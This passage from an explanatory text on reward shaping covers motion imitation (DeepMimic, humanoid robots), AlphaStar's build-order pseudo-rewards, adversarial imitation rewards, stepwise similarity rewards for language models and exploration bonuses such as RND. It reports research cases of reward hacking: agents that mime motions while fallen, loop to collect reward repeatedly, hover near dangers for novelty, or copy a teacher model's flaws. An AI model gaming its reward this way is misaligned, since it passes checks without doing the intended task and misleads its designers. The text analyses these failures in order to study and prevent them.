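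*DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) used this approach to teach simulated characters to walk, kick, vault and do somersaults. The main character, a humanoid 1.62 metres tall, learned each skill from a motion-capture clip of a person, usually between half a second and five seconds long. The clip gives a sequence of poses but no forces, so the policy has to learn by trial and error how to reach those poses without falling over. The policy also receives a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how far through the clip the character should be.

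The reward at each step, 30 times a second, is

r = 0.7 · (imitation reward) + 0.3 · (task reward)

where the task might be to hit a target. When there is no task, only the imitation reward counts. It is a weighted sum of four terms:

| What the program compares | Weight | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of each joint | 0.65 | exp(−2 · sum of squared errors, in radians) |
| Turning speed of each joint | 0.1 | exp(−0.1 · sum of squared errors) |
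| Positions of hands and feet | 0.15 | exp(−40 · sum of squared distances, in metres) |
| Centre of mass | 0.1 | exp(−10 · squared distance, in metres) |

Suppose both hands and both feet are 5 cm from their reference positions. The squared distances add up to 4 × 0.05² = 0.01, and the third term is exp(−0.4) ≈ 0.67. If all four are 30 cm off, the sum is 0.36 and the term is exp(−14.4), less than one millionth. Improving from 30 cm to 25 cm raises the term only to about 0.00005, whereas improving from 10 cm to 5 cm raises it from 0.20 to 0.67. The term therefore gives precise guidance near the reference and almost none far from it.

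Every term lies between 0 and 1, so the character never loses reward by continuing an episode. If Peng and colleagues had subtracted the errors instead, a clumsy character could have limited its losses by falling over, because a fall ends the episode.

### Random starts and early endings

The imitation reward alone was not enough for the more acrobatic skills. An episode normally begins at the start of the clip, so the character has to master the take-off of a backflip before it can practise the landing. Until it can land, jumping earns less than staying on the ground. It also has to complete a rotation by chance before it can discover that rotating earns a high reward.

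Peng and colleagues therefore use reference state initialization, which starts each episode at a random moment of the clip, with the character in the recorded pose and moving at the recorded speed. Some episodes begin with the character upside down in mid-air, so it can learn to land before it has learned to jump. Popov and colleagues similarly started their robot arm at points along a demonstrator's path.

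The second addition, early termination, ends the episode when a body part such as the torso or head touches the ground. The character earns no reward for the remaining time, which discourages falling. Ending the episode also improves the training data. A fallen character can rarely get back to the recorded motion, so without early termination, most of the data early in training would show it struggling on the ground.

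The next table shows the characters' scores with both additions and with each one removed. A score of 1 is the highest possible imitation return. In these tests, every character started from a fixed state, and falling did not end the episode.

| Skill | Without early termination | Without random starts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Spinkick | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Sideflip | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
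| Backflip | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Without early termination, some characters fell over and then mimed the motion while lying on the ground. They could still earn reward this way because joint angles and turning speeds make up 0.75 of the total weight, and a character can in principle match them in any position. Only the hands, feet and centre of mass have to be in the right place.

The backflip without random starts is more worrying. The character never learned to turn over in the air and only made a small backwards hop, yet it scored 0.73, compared with 0.79 for a character trained with both additions. A hop presumably matches much of the crouch, take-off and landing, which are the easy parts. Peng and colleagues found the problem by watching the motion, and a designer who looked only at the scores could easily have missed it. Most of the figures come from a single training run, although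 the researchers say the behaviour was consistent across repeated runs.

A similar problem arose when they gave one character several clips and rewarded it at each step for resembling the closest one. This worked for different kinds of walking and turning. When the clips were as different as a sideflip and a frontflip, the policy sometimes learned only some of them.

### Combining a reference with a task

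A recording shows one way of doing something, which may not suit the situation. Peng and colleagues tested this with two tasks in which the target's position changed between episodes. In one, the humanoid had to kick the target, and the reference was a spinning kick. In the other, it had to throw a ball at a target about three metres away, and the reference was a baseball pitch. They measured success over 100 trials.

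| Task | Both rewards | Imitation reward only | Task reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick the target | 99% | 19% | 55% |
| Hit the target with the ball | 75% | 5% | 93% |

Policies that only copied the clip rarely hit the target in either task. In the kicking task, adding the reference raised the success rate well above that of the task reward alone, as shaping is supposed to do.

In the throwing task, the character's success rate was 18 percentage points higher without the reference, because it ran towards the target with the ball still in its hand. The similarity bonus ruled out this solution, which was a drawback if the designers only cared about hitting the target. But if they wanted a throw, the task reward was incomplete, and the reference supplied the missing part.

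An unsuitable reference can also make an agent move badly even when it succeeds at its task. Peng and colleagues used a clip of a person walking on flat ground to train a simulated Atlas robot to climb irregular stairs. The robot learned to climb them, but awkwardly, and the researchers suspected that the clip was part of the reason.

### Following a human build order

An agent can also use a reference during training and do without it afterwards. DeepMind did this with AlphaStar, an agent for StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies. The agent has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, and a game involves thousands of actions. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) that an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will play worse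 if it switches to aircraft before it can use them well, so it is very unlikely to discover a good air strategy by random variation.

OpenAI Five's designers had written a long table of rewards for a similar game. AlphaStar's base reward was only 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and its designers relied on 971,000 recorded games between people. They first trained a network to predict the players' actions, then used it as the starting point for reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, they penalised the agent when its action probabilities differed from those of the original network. They also added "pseudo-rewards" for following a particular human strategy.

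To compute these rewards, the program takes a random human game and summarises it in two parts. The first is the build order, which lists the first 20 buildings and units in the order the player made them. The second lists the kinds of unit, building, effect and upgrade present during the game. The agent receives the summary as an input and earns more reward for matching it more closely.

The program compares build orders by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other. If the agent skips the second item but otherwise follows the human order, the distance is two, one edit for the missing item and one for the extra item at the end. A position-by-position comparison could find 19 differences, because every later item moves up one place.

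For the second part, the program uses the Hamming distance, which is the number of entries that differ. If the human player made both tanks and aircraft and the agent made only tanks, one entry differs. The agent could remove this difference by making a single aircraft and leaving it idle. Vinyals and colleagues don't report behaviour like this, and the reward for winning would discourage it, since an idle aircraft wastes resources. Each type of pseudo-reward was also active only 25% of the time.

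They used a smaller experiment, with one map and one of the game's three races, to test how much the human data contributed. Each row of the table adds something to the row above, except that the second agent had no reinforcement learning.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Predicting human actions only | 936 |
| Starting reinforcement learning from that network | 1,020 |
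| Adding the penalty for departing from it | 1,400 |
| Adding the strategy summaries | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts has a rating of 0 and the game's "very easy" opponent has 418. Reinforcement learning without human data therefore did worse than the weakest built-in opponent. The strategy summaries added 140 points, enough to win roughly six games in ten against the version without them. Among the uses of human data in reinforcement learning, only the step from 936 to 1,020 gained less. The last row seems to combine two changes, giving the agent the summary as an input and rewarding it for following the summary, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the pseudo-rewards.

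When AlphaStar played people online, it was free to choose its own strategy rather than follow a human one, and it ranked above 99.8% of rated players. The network trained only to predict human actions ranked above 84%. An agent trained with a similarity bonus can outperform its reference if the base reward measures success and the designers eventually let the agent depart from the reference.

### Learning what counts as similar

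In both DeepMimic and AlphaStar, people chose which features to compare, and Peng and colleagues listed this as a limitation of DeepMimic. Adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a second network to make the comparison. This network, the discriminator, takes state-action pairs from the expert's recordings and the agent's episodes, and estimates the probability D that each pair came from the expert. The agent earns reward for actions that the discriminator wrongly classifies as the expert's, and training alternates between the two networks.

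The designers then need a formula that turns D into a reward. The table shows three common choices.

| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three rewards increase with D, so each is highest for the action that looks most like the expert's. They differ in sign, which affects whether the agent gains by prolonging the episode or ending it sooner. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that this effect can matter more than resemblance to the expert.

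Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs D = 0.5 for every input. With the first formula, the agent receives a reward of 0.69 on every step, whatever it does. If γ is 0.99, the return is about 6.6 for an episode that lasts 10 steps and about 69 for one that never ends. With the second formula, the returns are about −6.6 and −69. An agent trained on the first formula should therefore keep the episode going, and one trained on the second should end it as soon as possible, although neither reward contains any information about the expert.

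Kostrikov and colleagues tried the first formula with D fixed at 0.5 in Hopper, a standard test in which a simulated one-legged robot earns reward for staying up and moving forward. Without any demonstrations, the agent reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's. This was better than behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict the expert's actions, although the cloned policy learned from only every twentieth step of the recordings. A good result in Hopper is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to imitate the expert.

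When the task is to finish quickly, the same formula causes trouble. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent can also step back from state 2 to state 1, and suppose that it does this once before finishing. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the agent's, so an ideal discriminator gives it D = 1/2. The move to the goal is half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the agent's, so its D is

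(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3

The expert never steps back, so the step back has a D of 0 and a reward of 0. With γ = 0.99, the direct route has a return of 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 ≈ 1.78. The route with the loop has a return of

0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 ≈ 2.44

The loop earns more because the agent gets the reward for the first move twice and the step back carries no penalty. The bicycle and corridor examples had the same flaw, though here nobody wrote the reward by hand. The reward would also draw an agent that already copies the expert perfectly away from the right behaviour, because D would be 0.5 for both of the expert's moves and adding a loop would raise the return from 1.38 to 2.05.

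Kostrikov and colleagues observed the failure with a simulated robot arm that had to either reach a block in as few steps as possible or push one block next to another. People recorded 600 demonstrations in virtual reality. When the reward was −log(1 − D), the arm completely failed to learn from them.

Using log D removes the incentive to loop but penalises every step, so it suits tasks the agent should finish quickly and fails in tasks where the agent needs to survive. The third formula can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily recognises the untrained agent, so D is low and nearly all rewards are negative. The agent may then learn to end its episodes early, before it has had a chance to imitate the expert.

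The underlying mistake is to give a reward of 0 after an episode ends, as the usual programs do. Zero is better than any negative reward and worse than any positive one. Kostrikov and colleagues treat the end as a state that the agent enters and never leaves, and score that state with the discriminator like any other. If the expert reaches it sooner or more often than the agent does, the reward for that state rises. With D = 0.5 everywhere, the agent now receives 0.69 per step both during and after the episode, so finishing early and carrying on both give a return of 69.

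With this repair, the arm quickly learned both tasks from the same kind of human demonstrations. But the algorithm Kostrikov and colleagues describe also uses the third formula, while the failed version used the first, so the new treatment of endings may not be the only reason for the improvement. The algorithm's other innovation, reusing old experience, reduced the number of steps agents needed by a factor of ten on average.

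DeepMimic's reward is also always positive, but this does no harm. The recorded motion advances with the clock, so the character cannot earn extra reward by lingering over an easy part, and the designers want it to stay on its feet. In a task that ends when the agent completes it, the same kind of reward would give the agent a reason not to finish.

### Humanoid robots since 2025

Researchers who train humanoid robots still use rewards much like DeepMimic's. *BeyondMimic* (2025) trained policies that reproduce minutes-long human motions on a real robot, with the same settings for every motion. According to *PHUMA* (2025), which lists its reward terms, one of them is

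exp(−(mean squared distance) / 0.3²)

for the positions of the tracked body parts in metres. If every part is 5 cm off, this term is 0.97, and at 30 cm it is still 0.37. DeepMimic's term for hands and feet would be 0.67 and practically zero. The wider tolerance gives a robot some guidance even when it is far from the reference, but less reason to correct the last few centimetres.

*BeyondMimic* also changed what the program compares. A robot will drift away from its position in the recording if someone pushes it or if its motors differ slightly from the simulation. If the reward depended on the exact location of every limb, a robot half a metre off course would earn almost nothing even for a perfect movement. The program therefore moves most of the reference to the robot's own torso or pelvis and compares the other body parts relative to that. It leaves out some body parts because many are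 so close together that tracking them all is unnecessary.

A policy that matches its reference well in simulation can still damage a robot, because the reward compares positions and speeds but not forces. *ECHO* (2026) warns that rewarding only resemblance often leads to destructive forces, and it adds other terms, including one for the time each foot spends in the air. *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* (2026) adds a penalty for excessive energy use. *Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Stochastic Motion Tokenization* (2026) penalises large joint accelerations and torques to reduce jitter. The designers of these systems know that smoothness and moderate effort go with good movement, so they use these penalties as known-attribute terms to make up for what the reference leaves out.

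The references themselves can be faulty. Humans and robots differ in proportions and weight, so a recording of a person may include poses that the robot cannot hold. *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* (2025) notes that the usual ways of editing a recording for a new situation often produce physically implausible motions. An agent rewarded for copying such a motion must either accept a lower score or fall. *OmniTrack* (2026) makes the reference consistent with physics before the robot learns to follow it. In six test motions, its tracking errors on the real robot were comparable to those in simulation.

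The newest of these systems, *Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Stochastic Motion Tokenization*, gets its references from a model that generates motions, so people do not have to record each one. It keeps DeepMimic's random starts. Some episodes begin in the middle of a reference motion, and others begin in a standing pose, from which the robot has to move into the reference motion on its own.

### Rewarding a language model for an expert's steps

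The same idea works for text. A language model learning to solve hard mathematics problems has a sparse reward, since it usually gets a reward only for a correct final answer. GRPO, a common training method, generates several solutions to each problem and compares each solution's reward with the group's average. If all the solutions are wrong, their rewards are the same, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

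Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from Google and UCLA, give the model a reward for each step that resembles an expert's. The expert is a stronger language model, whose solutions the researchers split into numbered steps. The learner sees the problem and the expert's steps so far. It writes down some private reasoning and then the next step. The program compares only the step with the expert's, which leaves the model free to reason in its own way. (Other methods score reasoning steps without a reference solution.)

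The similarity between the two steps is

R = 2M / T

where T is the combined length of the two texts and M is the length of the passages that match. To find M, the program takes the longest passage that the texts have in common, then looks for further matches to the left and right of it. Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score 0. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

This measures similarity of wording, regardless of whether the step is correct. Suppose the expert writes "3x = 12, so x = 4", which has 17 characters. A learner that writes "3x = 12, so x = 9" matches 16 of them and scores 2 × 16/34 ≈ 0.94. One that writes "Dividing by 3 gives 4" scores only about 0.26, although its answer is right. The researchers reduce this problem by giving the learner the title of the expert's next step, which makes it more likely to attempt the same thing, and they found that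 this also improved results.

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on about 1,000 difficult problems with solutions by DeepSeek R1. The table shows its average score on four sets of competition-level problems.

| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Imitating the expert's full reasoning word for word | 16.6 |
| Reward for the final answer | 24.5 |
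| Reward for the final answer, starting near the end of the solution | 26.6 |
| Similarity reward for the whole solution | 25.9 |
| Similarity reward for each step | 27.6 |
| Similarity reward for each step, then reward for the final answer | 28.3 |

Word-for-word imitation made the model considerably worse, and rewarding the final answer made almost no difference. The fourth method, a reverse curriculum like the one for the ring and the key, starts the model with part of the expert's solution already written. It came within one point of the stepwise similarity reward without comparing the model's wording to the expert's.

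These differences are small. Deng and colleagues point to the stepwise reward's score of 16.7% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 13.3% for the reverse curriculum. That test has only 30 problems, so the gap is a single problem. Averaging over 32 attempts at each problem gave about the same gap, 13.2% to 10.0%, which is better evidence. On the 2025 competition, the same kind of average put the stepwise reward slightly below the untrained model.

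Much of the improvement also depended on discarding uninformative examples. The program drops a step when all the learner's attempts at it get nearly the same similarity score, because comparing them teaches the learner little. Without this filter, the average fell to 24.7%, almost exactly the model's starting score. The model trained on final answers had a similar filter, so this one doesn't make the comparison unfair.

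The gains were larger in programming. Deng and colleagues trained a coding model on 5,000 recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixing software bugs. They split these into 134,000 steps and compared only the commands, such as a search for a file. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real bugs, the trained model fixed 14.8% when told which files to change and 8.6% when it had to find them itself. The original model fixed 5.8% and 3.2%. A 2024 model that learned by direct imitation fixed 8.4% and 4.2%, but it predates the recordings, so some of the difference may come from better demonstrations.

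An agent that earns reward for resembling an expert also earns it for copying the expert's mistakes. All the recordings of Claude ended in a correct repair, but a successful repair can include a pointless search or a wrong turn, and the learner earns as much for matching those commands as for matching the useful ones. Deng and colleagues mention earlier research on "teacher hacking", in which a model picks up the particular flaws of the model it learns from, and on how a teacher's ability limits the student. Training on final answers afterwards gives the learner a reason to depart from the expert where the expert is wrong or there is a better method. In their mathematics experiments, this stage raised the average by 0.7 points.

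## Exploration bonuses: Montezuma's Revenge and the noisy television

An exploration bonus rewards the agent for reaching states it has rarely seen, so it needs no recording of an expert and no measure of distance to a goal. Researchers have tested such bonuses most often on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from 1984 in which an explorer collects keys and treasure in an underground maze. In the first room, the explorer has to climb down ladders, cross a gap and jump over a rolling skull to reach a key. The explorer scores no points before reaching the key and can lose a life with one bad jump.

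*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent acting at random finds this key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. Later rewards are hundreds of steps apart even in perfect play. Early neural-network agents that did well at many other Atari games could not reliably leave the first room, which made the game a standard test of exploration.

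### Counting visits

The simplest exploration bonus is the count bonus, β/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s and β is the bonus's weight. It declines slowly and is still 0.01β on the ten-thousandth visit. An agent that visits the same state ten thousand times collects about 199β in total before discounting. With β/N(s), which researchers have also used, it collects about 10β.

Counting works in a small grid but not with a screen full of pixels, where almost every picture is new. In 2016 Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They trained a model to estimate the probability ρ of seeing each screen, given the screens so far. After the model trains on the current screen once more, its estimate for that screen rises to ρ′, and the pseudo-count is

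N̂ = ρ / (ρ′ − ρ)

A screen counts as having been seen ten times if its probability rises from 0.010 to 0.011, and once if its probability doubles. A screen the agent has never visited can have a high pseudo-count if it resembles familiar ones. With this bonus, an agent explored 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and scored 6,600 in its best game.

### Rewarding prediction errors

Another way to detect novelty is to measure how badly a network predicts what will happen next. Pathak and colleagues introduced the best-known version, the intrinsic curiosity module, in 2017. One network turns each screen s into a short list of numbers φ(s), called features. A second network takes the features before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. Training on this guess makes the features keep what the agent can affect and drop much of the rest, such as drifting clouds. A third network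 takes the current features and the action, and predicts the next features, φ̂(s′). The bonus is its squared error:

F = ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The third network trains on the agent's experience, so its errors, and with them the bonus, shrink in places the agent knows well.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. With Pathak's features, the agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the agent learned to keep the ball in play. Each hit made a new pattern of bricks, while losing brought back the full wall, which the agent could already predict.

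The researchers suggest that curiosity works so well because game designers place new sights where they want players to go. Curiosity did not help in games where the score had little to do with novelty, and in a few games the curious agent did worse than random play.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) replaces the prediction of the future with a simpler problem. It uses two networks that both take in the current screen. The first, called the target, has random weights that never change. It turns each screen into a list of numbers f(s), which mean nothing but are always the same for the same screen. The second, called the predictor, trains to reproduce those numbers on the screens the agent visits. The bonus is the predictor's error:

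F = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The error is small on screens like those the predictor has trained on and large on unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues checked this by training a predictor on handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of examples of another digit. Its error on that digit fell as the number of examples rose.

The agent also estimates its future game rewards and its future bonuses separately, because only the bonus estimate continues past the end of a game. If it stopped there, dying would mean losing all the novelty the agent might still find, and the agent would become too cautious. The estimate of game rewards ends with the game, because otherwise the agent could find a reward near the start, die on purpose and collect it again in the next game.

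The table shows average scores at the end of training on six games that are hard to explore. Most of the experiments used 1.97 billion frames, or about a year of continuous play.

| Game | No bonus | Error in predicting the next screen | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
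| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

RND made a large difference in three of the six games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one longer run finished the level once. Finishing it requires opening two doors in a row at the end. The level has six doors but only four single-use keys, so the agent has to walk past two easier doors to save keys for the final two. Opening the easier doors earns points immediately, and the bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh those points. Burda and colleagues concluded that RND handles short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that extend over a whole level.

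RND set records on Montezuma's Revenge, Venture and Gravitar in 2018, but other methods have long since passed them. Go-Explore (Ecoffet and colleagues, 2019), which saves promising states and returns to them before exploring further, averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge. Never Give Up (2020) combines RND with a second bonus for states that are new within the current episode. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), it was the first algorithm to score above zero on Pitfall! without demonstrations or hand-crafted features. Its successor, Agent57, beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set.

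### The noisy television

A prediction-error bonus relies on errors fading with practice, which happens for anything the network can learn but not for pure chance. Suppose a maze contains a door that always opens when pushed and a lamp that turns red or green at random. If red is 0 and green is 1, an untrained network that predicts 0.5 for the lamp has a squared error of 0.25, and training cannot reduce it. The error for the door may also start at 0.25, but it soon falls to zero.

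With γ = 0.99, an agent that watches the lamp forever has a return of 0.25/(1 − 0.99) = 25, far more than it would get from a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Multiplying the bonus by 0.01 reduces the lamp's return to 0.25, which is still more than the discounted value of any such goal over about 138 steps away. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which the agent finds a television showing static and never leaves.

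In their study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues tested the noisy television problem in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 only for reaching the goal. It never got there without a curiosity bonus, but with one it usually learned to get there every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

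They had built it because they had not seen the problem in their experiments on games. The problem appeared soon afterwards in Montezuma's Revenge. To stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, researchers often make the game repeat the previous action at random. An agent near the edge of a room then can't predict whether its next step will lead into the next room. Agents rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen learned to go back and forth between two rooms. Their average score in the table is 400, about a sixth of what agents scored with no bonus.

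Some bonuses resist the television better than others:

- **Learning progress.** In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the reduction in error instead of the error. Static offers no reduction, so its reward is zero. Burda and colleagues note that such measures tend to be expensive to compute.
- **Pathak's features.** These leave out noise that the agent cannot affect, but an agent with a remote control can affect the television. This is why the maze included an action for changing the channel.
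- **Counts.** If the television has 30 channels, it adds only 30 pictures, and the bonus for each one fades. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that counting reliably avoided noisy televisions in small grid worlds. With true static, however, every picture would be new and earn the full bonus.
- **Random network distillation.** The predictor only has to describe the picture already on the screen, and the target network always gives the same answer for that picture. Chance therefore does not make the problem unsolvable, although the predictor may need many examples of static before it does well on new ones.

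### Agents that courted danger

RND has a different weakness. Once an agent had collected all the game rewards it could reliably get, it often started interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!.

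"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" suggests that dangerous states stay novel because they are hard to reach. An agent can stand on a safe ledge for thousands of steps but spends only a moment above a skull, so the predictor sees few such screens and its error on them stays high. The agent may also take more risks because its bonuses continue into the next game, so it loses less future reward by dying than it would if they stopped at death.

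This behaviour does little harm in a game where the agent has already collected the points it can reach. With a real robot, an exploration bonus could reward near-accidents for the same reason.

### Results beyond Montezuma's Revenge

Papers that introduced new bonuses often used different learning algorithms and amounts of training, so their scores are hard to compare. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested several bonuses with the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and 200 million frames of training. They tuned the settings on Montezuma's Revenge and used them unchanged on other games. For comparison, they trained an agent without a bonus that occasionally took a random action.

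On Montezuma's Revenge, all the bonuses beat occasional random actions, and the 2016 pseudo-count did as well as the newer methods, reaching about 5,000 points. On the other games that are hard to explore, no bonus had a visible advantage. Occasional random actions beat the bonuses by a significant margin on Gravitar.

They also tested games that need little exploration, such as Space Invaders. There, RND and Pathak's curiosity bonus did no better than occasional random actions, and pseudo-counts did worse on every game except Seaquest. An agent that already finds plenty of reward gains little from a bonus and may give up points to collect one.

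This seems to conflict with the earlier table, in which RND raised the score on Venture from 0 to 1,859. But the agents in that table used a different learning algorithm and about ten times as many frames. Ali Taïga and colleagues also left out some of RND's supporting techniques, which its inventors had found important. So their results don't show that RND is useless on these games, but they do suggest that some of the progress credited to exploration bonuses came from better learning algorithms, and that success on Montezuma's Revenge is weak evidence of success on other games.

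### How bonuses change behaviour

A score can also hide changes in how an agent behaves. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) measured these changes in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which the agent sees only the cells near it. They mostly chose tasks an agent can learn without a bonus, so they could compare its behaviour with and without one. In DoorKey, the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door. Empty is a bare room, FourRooms hides the goal in one of four rooms, and RedBlueDoors requires opening two doors in the right order.

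The researchers tested a count bonus, Pathak's curiosity bonus and an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choice of actions random. They trained ten agents for each combination of task and bonus. Besides the return, they measured policy divergence, which is the absolute difference between the share of time spent in each cell with and without the bonus, added up over all cells. If one agent spends all its time in one corridor and another splits its time evenly between that corridor and another, the divergence is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. It is 0 for identical behaviour and 2 for agents that never visit the same cells.

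| Bonus | DoorKey | Empty | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Entropy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Curiosity | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The bonuses changed behaviour, sometimes for the better. In DoorKey, two of the ten agents without a bonus never learned the task, while all those with the count or curiosity bonus did. In a larger version, only agents with the count bonus ever succeeded, and just four in ten of those did.

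In FourRooms, all three bonuses lowered the average return. Agents with the entropy or curiosity bonus spent too much time looking around inside rooms, which the researchers interpret as reward hacking. In RedBlueDoors, agents with the entropy bonus went to the red door and then seemed to ignore the blue one.

High divergence is not necessarily bad, because the agents without a bonus were often inefficient. In Empty, the entropy bonus produced both the highest divergence and a nearly perfect route. The results also don't include a measure of how much two agents without a bonus differ from each other, so some of the divergence may be ordinary variation between training runs.

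### Fading or limiting the bonus

The simplest repair is to make the bonus fade on a schedule. Yuan and colleagues multiply it by

β_t = β₀(1 − κ)^t

where t is the training step and κ is a small decay rate. With κ = 0.00001, the bonus falls to half after about 69,000 steps and to 1% after about 460,000. The designers have to guess how long the agent needs to explore. If the bonus fades before the agent finds its first reward, the agent is left with the sparse reward it could not learn from. If it fades too late, the agent spends much of its training on the wrong behaviour.

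Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, adjust the exploration bonus's weight automatically. They require an agent trained with the bonus to earn at least as much task reward as one trained without it. The weight rises when exploration helps and falls when it interferes with the task. Forbes and colleagues object that the method requires additional networks and settings and doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

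### Turning the bonus into a potential

Forbes and colleagues' own method, potential-based intrinsic motivation, does provide that guarantee. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, numbered N − 1, when the program replaces the bonus with

F′ = −Σ γ^(n − (N − 1)) · F_n

where the sum runs over all earlier steps n. *ELLA* used the same kind of deduction for its subgoals, but only when the agent succeeded. Here it applies to every episode, so the discounted bonuses always add up to zero, as in other potential-based shaping, and no policy can profit from them. The method works for any bonus that does not depend on actions the agent has yet to take, which includes counts, curiosity and RND.

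The bonuses help even though they always add up to zero, because the deduction comes late. The agent first learns that new places earn reward and only later that this reward is deducted at the end of the episode. By then, the agent may have found the real reward. Forbes and colleagues delay the deduction for this reason.

The delay can also mislead the agent. Exploration bonuses are nearly always positive, so the last step brings a large penalty, and the agent may learn to avoid the end of an episode, which is often where the goal is. Forbes and colleagues tried two remedies. One subtracts the average bonus from each step's bonus, so the final penalty is close to zero on average. The other, an example of what they call generalized reward matching, subtracts each bonus a fixed number of steps after adding it.

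They tested these methods on DoorKey with a bonus of α/n, where n is the number of visits to a state in the current episode. This bonus can reward delay. Suppose the agent is one step from a goal worth 1 and has visited its current cell once. With γ = 0.995, waiting one step reduces the goal's discounted value by 0.005. With α = 0.025, the second visit earns 0.0125, so the agent gains by waiting. The table shows results for these settings, in which an episode ends after 640 steps if the agent has not reached the goal.

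| Bonus | Training steps needed (millions) | Steps per episode after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Did not learn | 635 |
| Ordinary | 6.07 | 62.0 |
| Taken back at the end | Did not learn | 635 |
| Taken back at the end, average subtracted | 1.26 | 51.2 |
| Taken back after ten steps | 1.18 | 37.6 |

With the ordinary bonus, the agent learned to reach the goal but still wandered on the way. Taking the bonus back after ten steps made learning about five times faster and removed most of the wandering. The first method that takes the bonus back failed completely, even though it has the same guarantee as the second and third, so the guarantee alone was not enough.

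With a weaker bonus and γ = 0.99, the advantage was smaller because the ordinary bonus did little harm. Agents with the ordinary bonus needed 37.3 steps to reach the goal, compared with 35.9 for agents without a bonus.

The converted bonuses also failed to make behaviour more normal in the MiniGrid tests by Villalobos-Arias and colleagues. The average divergence across three bonuses and four tasks was 0.59 with ordinary bonuses and 0.60 with bonuses converted by reward matching. Conversion improved some results: six in ten count-bonus agents solved the large DoorKey task with it, compared with four in ten without it. The guarantee applies to the optimal policy, which agents with limited training may never reach.

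In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three corrections to RND's bonus in Montezuma's Revenge: potential-based intrinsic motivation, generalized reward matching and a bonus that fades to zero. None beat ordinary RND. Long episodes are one likely difficulty for methods that deduct the bonus at the end. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps requires a deduction of about 23,000.

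Their new method changes the bonus only when the bonus would alter which action is best. If an action is worse than the best one under the game's own reward, the program caps its bonus so that the action stays worse. If the action is one of the best, the program raises its bonus where necessary to keep it among the best. They report that this beat ordinary RND on Montezuma's Revenge. Their proof applies to an ideal version that has access to the true value of every action, while the working program uses its networks' estimates.

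### Exploration bonuses for language models

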